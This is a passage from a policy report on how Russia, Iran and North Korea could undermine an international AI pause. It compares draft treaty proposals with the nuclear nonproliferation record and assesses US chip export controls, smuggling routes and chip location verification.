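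Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution for its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that many members, including the United States, still don't accept the withdrawal as valid. Their objection has made little practical difference. The freeze had left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in North Korea, and once the inspectors had gone, it extracted the plutonium from them. Inspection had delayed this by eight years, but the material for several bombs was still in the country when the deal collapsed. An AI agreement that only made members switch off their chips would have the same weakness, because they would still have the chips if it collapsed.

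China and Russia also protected North Korea. China voted for United Nations sanctions after the 2006 test but remained North Korea's main trading partner. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean munitions, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

### Iran's position inside the treaty

Iran has been a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies.

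In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It also agreed to much closer inspection. In return, the other side lifted most sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. That would give other governments time to notice and respond.

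Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its duties to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise.

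Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. They also ended most inspections. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors were due to make their first visit to the new Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began, and they have still never seen it. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of uranium as highly enriched as Iran's, so inspectors have missed about 17 checks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, has said Iran's stock of this uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs.

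In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September some members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). But Iran was still a member on 23 November, when parliament was waiting for the leadership's decision, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported.

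Iran and the IAEA are now deadlocked over inspections. In Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), IAEA chief Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to grant access. Iran told the agency that it has a "firm commitment" to resume full inspections when conditions permit, but won't discuss them while the American president threatens further attacks. Its ambassador says that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring blames the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

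It is harder to establish whether the bombing has made Iran want a weapon more. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among Iran's powerful groups. But Iranian politicians were threatening to leave the treaty long before 2025, and the leadership hasn't left. Iraq is a worrying precedent, because after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later.

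### Why the two cases support opposite policies

People who favour bargaining can point out that inspection held back North Korea's nuclear programme for eight years and Iran's for at least three. Iran was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States left it, so the usual reply, that North Korea cheated, doesn't apply to Iran. A government considering an AI agreement may find the American withdrawal the most discouraging episode, because obeying the rules gave Iran no lasting protection.

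North Korean officials draw a similar lesson from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested a bomb. Using or threatening force may therefore delay one country's programme but lead several others to speed up theirs.

North Korea was also harder to attack than Iran even before it had nuclear weapons, because of its artillery and its alliance with China. Russia and China have given Iran diplomatic support, but neither has fought for it. A holdout from an AI agreement would similarly be safest if it had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Russia would not need a protector because it has its own nuclear weapons.

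### How two AI proposals treat holdouts

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and restrict research into better training methods. The United States and China would govern the agreement together, and each could veto its decisions. Other governments might join them in this role later.

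Scher and colleagues want much harsher rules for holdouts than the nuclear treaty has, because they think the world could survive three or four new nuclear powers but might not survive a single superintelligence. Only members could own chips that might help build one. They would have to keep those chips under supervision and refuse to supply chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Any member could respond to credible evidence that a state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally begin with sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, and as a last resort it could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware.

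Members would promise not to treat an attack on their data centres as a provocation, and the attacker would promise not to take territory or overthrow the government. A state outside the agreement would have made no such promise, so bombing data centres in Russia or North Korea would risk nuclear war whatever the members had agreed. The threat is most believable against Iran, but Iran probably has fewer chips than Russia, so the others have less reason to attack it.

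The draft also addresses the problem posed by North Korea's fuel rods. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, let inspectors remove or disable every large group of AI chips on its territory. A government leaving to build something dangerous would presumably refuse, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. They suggest stronger options, such as remote switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These wouldn't depend on the departing government's cooperation, but they would have to work perfectly against owners with years to study them.

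Finke worries instead that a holdout will make members need to leave. In his scenario the NATO countries and China sign, so Russia, Iran and North Korea are all possible outsiders. The agreement would last five years and could be extended by two, and a member could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider obtained enough chips to match the members and started building, the members could leave in time to stay ahead.

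A clause that lets a frightened member leave quickly also helps a member that wants to race. That member would have to wait four months, and under Finke's plan it could keep its chips. Finke recognises the problem and would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. On that reasoning, keeping Russia, Iran and North Korea away from large stocks of chips would both slow them down and let the United States and China make firmer promises to each other.

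### What inspectors would have to find

| | What inspectors could look for | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Uranium supplies, centrifuge parts, traces of uranium | A small underground plant |
| AI chips | Sales and shipping records from a few manufacturers | Smuggled chips in small groups |
| Data centres | Electricity use, heat and cooling equipment | A few thousand chips at an ordinary industrial site |
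| Training methods | Researchers' jobs and publications | An idea that a small team keeps to itself |
| Copied weights | Chips that could run them | The copy itself |

Large data centres are probably easier to find than enrichment plants, because they use so much electricity. Smaller ones are harder to find. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require members to declare any group of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). A state could split 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, each small enough to fit in an office. Members would have promised not to do this, and the slow connections between the groups would make training harder. Better methods for training with scattered chips would make splitting them up much more useful, so the draft also restricts research on those methods.

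The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared sites with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues, so monitoring on this scale is possible when governments allow it. The Isfahan plant shows how little it helps when a government doesn't cooperate.

Nuclear inspection offers no close precedent for monitoring AI training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. That might work for researchers in California or Beijing who want to keep a legal career, but it would be much less effective against a dozen good mathematicians working for the Russian state.

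Inspectors cannot keep track of a model's weights once they are published. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, so they instead limit further training to 10²³ operations. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and their speed, a holdout with 10,000 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about seven hours. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than the model before it.

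In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not yet dangerous enough to need much monitoring in use. They warned that if developers trained more dangerous models before an agreement, it would have to control running models as well as training them, and running them is harder to check. The models Chinese companies have published since have made that warning more relevant.

### Does one holdout defeat a pause?

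A holdout limits how long an unenforced pause in AI development can last, but a pause of two years may still be worth having. A common objection to any pause is that a single country could ignore it and build the dangerous system alone. Scher and colleagues partly agree, which is why they want the pause to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

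The limit depends mainly on how many chips the holdout has and how fast training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ operations to train with today's methods, ten times the size of the run in the earlier example, and that the holdout trains for one year once this becomes feasible. Nobody knows the real number. With the same assumptions about chips as before, the holdout would finish after about this long:

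| Holdout's chips | Methods improve threefold each year | Methods improve 1.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 3 years | 6 years |

Slower research more than doubles the time available in every row of the table. Most improvements so far have come from researchers in the leading countries, who often publish them or carry them to new employers, so an agreement that stopped their work would also slow the holdout. This is a reason to restrict research as well as chips, but policing what scientists may study would be a serious drawback.

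A holdout could also move faster than the average rates suggest if it made one large discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. In the slow case, a discovery of that size would shorten the time for a holdout with 10,000 chips from 12 years to about seven. A holdout that started from a downloaded model could also be quicker than the table suggests.

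The number of chips a holdout can get depends largely on whether the United States and China both enforce the agreement. If both refuse to supply chips, North Korea and Iran might never have more than a few thousand, and those would gradually wear out. If China sold Russia 100,000, the pause would be years shorter even though China had stopped training. Either government could also protect a friendly country by blocking inspections. Under the MIRI draft, both have to approve a surprise inspection, so China could block one in Russia even if Russia had joined.

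How much the holdouts matter depends on what the pause is for. If researchers needed two years to test a new method of controlling AI, none of the holdouts in the table would be quick enough to spoil the pause. Scher and colleagues think the pause may have to last for decades. In that case, the objection is basically right unless somebody stops the holdout, by agreement or by force.

A holdout could also end a pause much sooner, without building anything, by frightening one of the leaders into quitting. This happened to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The United States left in 2002. According to Finke, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". North Korea and Iran weren't parties to the treaty, and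 neither had a missile that could reliably reach the United States. Bush had other reasons, and some of his officials had disliked the treaty for years. But the episode shows that a weak third state can give a superpower a reason, or an excuse, to leave an agreement with another.

An AI holdout would be an even better excuse, because rumours about a secret project would be hard to disprove. Regular, trusted estimates of the AI models Russia, Iran and North Korea could train might therefore help a pause as much as another round of sanctions.

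### What might persuade them to join

A ban on frontier training would prohibit something Russia, Iran and North Korea can't do anyway. They also have good reason to want the United States and China to pause, since a pause would delay any AI that could find Russia's submarines. But if the United States and China would pause regardless, the three states would get this benefit without joining, so the agreement would have to offer them something more.

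Scher and colleagues emphasise the offer of supervised access to chips. This could appeal to Russia, which has struggled to buy advanced chips even from China. Russia would probably also want a seat beside the United States and China, since it is used to having a veto in the Security Council. Granting it a veto would be a major concession, because Russia could block inspections of itself and its friends. A role in discussions without a veto, which the draft allows for, might be a reasonable compromise, but Russia could easily take it as an insult.

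Iran would mainly want not to be attacked. The Free Beacon argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That is plausible for Japan and South Korea, but the United States is very unlikely to defend Iran. It could promise not to bomb Iran, but Iran has little reason to believe such a promise now.

Inspections would worry Iran too. It has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it insists that inspectors keep what they learn confidential. Under the MIRI draft, the inspecting body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Members would also have to gather their chips in a few declared places, which Scher and colleagues recommend partly because such places are easier to disable. Iranian generals would see the declared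 sites as potential targets. Iran might accept inspectors from neutral countries who reported only whether it was complying, but the United States would have to trust their judgement.

Past experience will also make Iran and North Korea discount anything the United States promises for later. Suppose Iranian leaders think each new American presidential term brings a 50% chance that the United States will abandon the deal. The chance that it survives three terms is then 12.5%, so a benefit due after that is worth only an eighth as much to them as a certain one. Delivering more of the benefits early would help, but a dishonest government could then take them and leave the deal. Continuous benefits that a supplier can cut off, such as rented computing power in another country, avoid much of this problem. Russian leaders, however, would remember how quickly Western companies cut Russia off in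 2022.

North Korea may be the hardest to persuade. It values secrecy more than computing power, and it already gets money through theft. It would want relief from sanctions and some acceptance of its nuclear weapons, which the United States has always refused to give. It might be easier to let North Korea stay outside an AI treaty but have Chinese inspectors count its chips. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a separate agreement with the agency and the United States. The United States would have to take China's word for the chip count, but the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

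## What export controls can and cannot do against these states

How much AI Russia, Iran and North Korea can train and run depends on how many chips they can get, whether or not they join an agreement. American export controls are the main tool for keeping that number low. They bar companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad without a licence.

### The rules in December 2026

American export rules amount to a near-total embargo on these three states. An exporter needs a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, the American catalogue of sensitive goods, and the government's stated policy is to refuse. The rule, eCFR's *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, allows exceptions for a few purposes, such as flight safety and humanitarian aid. It also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can apply to a chip made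 in Taiwan. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, the Treasury runs a comprehensive embargo on Iran, and exporters to North Korea need a licence for everything except basic food and medicine.

The dispute in Washington over chip exports is mostly about China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2024) shows that exceptions allowing some dealings in chips with arms-embargoed countries such as China do not extend to Russia or Iran. In August 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, Reason (2025) reported. The Senate may now try to restrict sales to China. Tim Scott, who chairs its banking committee, backed bills to do so on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

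The chip rules long left a gap for rented computing power, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* explains. BIS narrowed it in November 2026. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days. Chinese developers were the main concern, but the rule should also make it harder for Sberbank or Yandex to rent a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Kazakhstan. It would do little to stop a Chinese company from renting Huawei chips to them.

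The United States now seems to have no rule specifically about model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 barred companies from sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to arms-embargoed countries but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) noted that the rule was still law a year later, but Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the department has since formally repealed it. If the repeal removed the weight control, closed weights now depend on developers' own security and general sanctions for protection, though an export rule would not stop a thief anyway.

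### How a chip gets to a sanctioned buyer

Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers, which often hold eight chips each. A distributor then sells the servers to a company in a country where chips are easier to buy. The buyer may be a shell company, or a real company that orders far more computing power than it could use. It claims the servers are for its own use, then passes them to a trading firm, which ships them to Russia. The distributor is supposed to check its own customer, but the servers are hard to trace after that sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

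The largest known case of chip smuggling to Russia went through an Indian pharmaceutical company. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia this way in six months. That is about $37,500 per chip, not much more than the $30,000 assumed earlier for an ordinary purchase, so smuggling doesn't seem to have made chips prohibitively expensive.

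This one deal supplied nearly as many chips as the 9,000 that Sberbank has reportedly gathered since 2022. If both reports are right, they suggest that Russia has obtained at least 9,000 to 17,000 advanced chips, depending on how much the two figures overlap. An undiscovered deal of the same size would raise the total a lot. The 84% fall in Russia's recorded imports of AI chips doesn't rule out smuggling on this scale, because smugglers can give customs a false description. No comparable public figure exists for Iran or North Korea. Iran can probably get small numbers of chips, because it has decades of practice in buying restricted electronics through front companies.

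China gets far more smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, about 80 times the Indian shipment. In March the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, Sputnik reported. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Networks on this scale could supply Russia with a few thousand chips with little extra effort.

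Some Chinese companies got chips without smuggling by buying them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. They may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way, according to one source cited in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. BIS responded in May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that such purchases have needed a licence since 2023. The same requirement applies to a Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai.

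On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls the new statement his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

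The senators were concerned with China. In his opening statement, Scott complained about third-country intermediaries and about Chinese developers renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission therefore doesn't improve the estimates for Russia or Iran, though smugglers could use the same intermediaries to supply either country.

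### What a location check can prove

One of the bills before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. The leading method uses "landmark servers" at known places, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

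greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Moscow, about 8,100 kilometres away, would need at least 81 milliseconds. Satellite positioning works less well for locating chips because its signals don't penetrate data centre walls and are easy to fake.

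A fast answer is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one might just mean that the network is busy. A chip with no internet connection won't answer, and a careful owner may have good reasons to keep it offline. A smuggler could also try to copy a chip's secret key onto another device and leave that device in Malaysia to answer. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a secret key. They re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

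*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that a system for tracking chips through signals backed by physical inspections is feasible, at a "non-trivial" cost. The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but its shortcomings have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* is more sceptical, arguing that the proposal doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

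The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose "periodic" inspections as the method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could hide the evidence if they knew when inspectors were coming.

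The act also wouldn't bring back a chip that had already left. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the act doesn't require a kill switch. The act's main benefit would be exposing a dishonest buyer before the next order. If the Indian company's 8,000 chips had left at a steady rate and a check had stopped the trade after one month, only about 1,300 would have reached Russia.

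### Checking the customers of cloud companies

A cloud company can check a customer's registration, owners and payments. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the repealed Diffusion Rule advised providers that helped a foreign customer train a very powerful model to also ask whether the customer planned to export it. A customer who planned to break the law could lie in response.

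False identities are a bigger problem. North Koreans who can get jobs under false names should have little trouble opening an online account. A hacking unit could rent through a reseller or spread its use over several accounts. It could also stay well below whatever BIS decides is "significant", since running one copy of a large stolen model takes only about 32 chips.

Unlike chip sellers, cloud companies can cut off a customer as soon as they learn who it is. They are also much more likely to notice a frontier training run, in which one customer uses thousands of chips for months.

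### Success depends on the aim

Export controls could be used to stop a state from training a frontier model, limit how many copies of a model it can run, or prevent it from using a dangerous model at all. The table again assumes H100-class chips, a training run of 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and a stolen model with 2 trillion weights.

| Chips the state gets | Time to train a model | Copies it can run instead | AI agents at work |
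|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 2,500 years | 1 | 16 |
| 1,300 | 61 years | 40 | 640 |
| 8,000 | 10 years | 250 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | About 3,100 | 50,000 |

Export controls are most effective at preventing frontier training. Russia would need perhaps 100,000 chips for this, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. The Russian government could afford that, so the embargo and the worldwide chip shortage are probably a large part of what stops it. It would also be hard to hide such a large operation from every supplier, shipper and intelligence agency. This protection would weaken if the leaders in AI development paused.

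The number of AI agents a state can run falls in proportion to its chip supply, so if enforcement cuts Russia's supply by 90%, Russia can run 90% fewer agents. That would hamper a hacking campaign that depends on trying thousands of targets, but it would do less to slow a weapons laboratory, where a few agents might answer all the scientists' questions.

Preventing any use of a dangerous model would require stopping almost every small shipment. Suppose a state tries to smuggle in 32 chips at a time, enough to run one copy of a very large model, and the authorities have a 90% chance of catching each attempt. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After 20 attempts, it is 88%. Enforcement that stops nine chips in ten would make a frontier training run hopeless, but it would probably still let the state run one copy. Smaller models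 need fewer chips, and APT28 used one that fits on a single chip. New export rules also can't affect the chips Russia already has.

Russia's failure to train a frontier model does not show that export controls keep dangerous AI from Russia. Nor does a successful smuggling ring show that the controls have failed, since 8,000 chips are useless for competing at the frontier. Keeping a state from competing at the frontier and keeping dangerous AI from it are separate aims, and Toner criticises people who blur them by using the threat of terrorism to argue for controls they want for other reasons.

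### Why controls on China affect what others can download

The open-weight models that Russia, Iran and North Korea are most likely to use come from China. Export controls that slow Chinese developers could therefore delay the free release of a dangerous model, even if they keep no more chips out of Russia itself.

If China lost all its smuggled chips, a rough calculation suggests that a typical Chinese developer would be delayed by about 4.4 months, almost as long as the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Epoch AI's estimates imply that these chips make up about a third of China's computing power, so the developer would have two-thirds as much without them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the developer would need to wait ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.37 years to train an equally capable model.

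The real delay would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies would keep adding chips and could rely more on distillation or, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, on post-training. Reason argues that the controls have also pushed China towards self-sufficiency without doing much to slow its AI sector. But Chinese developers still smuggle Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese substitutes aren't yet good or plentiful enough.

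Beijing could delay the spread of dangerous models more directly by asking its companies not to publish their weights, but American pressure over chips may make Beijing less willing to do so. This drawback should matter little to a government that mainly fears Chinese power. If the main fear is that North Korea will get a model that can design pathogens, it might be reasonable to let China have some chips in exchange for a reliable promise to keep such models closed, though Washington would need a way to check that Beijing kept the promise.

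### What each side recommends

People who think distant states barely matter have written little about detailed policy towards them, so their column is partly inferred from their argument.

| | Distant states barely matter | Deny dangerous AI to rogue actors | Expect spread and defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Concentrate on the United States and China | Track advanced chips worldwide and inspect their owners | Limit who can build huge clusters, not who owns a few chips |
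| Closed weights | Guard them from the other leading power | Guard them from terrorists, criminals and insiders first | Guard the newest models to gain time |
| Open-weight models | Worry mainly about those at the frontier | Keep the dangerous ones unpublished | Delay the dangerous ones, then expect them to spread |
| Defence | Use the leaders' stronger systems | Add DNA screening and model safeguards | Make it the main effort, in hospitals, utilities and public health |

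The three camps share more common ground than the debate suggests. Even Toner is open to including each of the three levers of denial in a wider strategy. All three camps could accept the existing embargo on large chip shipments to Russia, Iran and North Korea. They could also accept better security at AI companies, DNA screening, and a few months' delay before anyone publishes a model that its developer has found to be dangerous.

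The main disagreements are about a worldwide register of chips and lasting limits on open-weight models. A register meant only to stop large clusters could ignore small owners, so it would cost much less than one meant to keep every terrorist or hostile government from running a dangerous model.

### Objections to the controls

Much of the burden of export controls falls on businesses and friendly governments. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, so a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a licence when Amazon does not. BIS justifies the requirement by the risk of diversion in those countries, and the smuggling cases partly support this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control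 the Future* argues that such policies can blur the line between protecting national security and protecting established companies, and recommends putting more effort into securing AI where people use it.

Companies lose little from restrictions on the three states themselves. The Indian company's shipment was worth about half a day of Amazon's planned capital spending this year. Restrictions on China and intermediary countries lose companies much more. Sputnik reported that three firms that develop location technology told Congress that better checks could speed up export approvals and increase sales. These firms would profit if the checks were required, but their argument is reasonable because an official who can check where chips are has less reason to refuse a sale.

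Sanctions may also push Russia, Iran and North Korea closer to China and to one another. Russia already relies on Chinese models, but the evidence for a technological bloc is still weak, since China has been slow to supply even Sberbank with chips. Russian dependence could help with an AI agreement, because China could enforce it by withholding technology. That would work only if China wanted to enforce the agreement, and export controls aimed at China may make it less willing to do so.

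The Russian and Iranian governments see the controls as a way to preserve American dominance. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that foreign dominance of AI in Russia would be dangerous, and Iranian leaders have long described Western limits on their nuclear programme as a kind of apartheid. American officials have made this accusation easy to believe. According to GAO, when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the department said one aim was to "maintain global AI dominance". When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

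Supporters can reply that a rule may serve American interests and still make everyone safer, as American efforts to secure Russian nuclear material did in the 1990s. That argument is reasonable for a model that could help start an epidemic, because the epidemic would also threaten Russia and Iran. It is much less persuasive for ordinary business software, which the embargo on Russia also covers. Neutral countries such as India and Malaysia have to be persuaded too, because smugglers need companies there, and an exemption for American firms alone gives their governments little reason to help.
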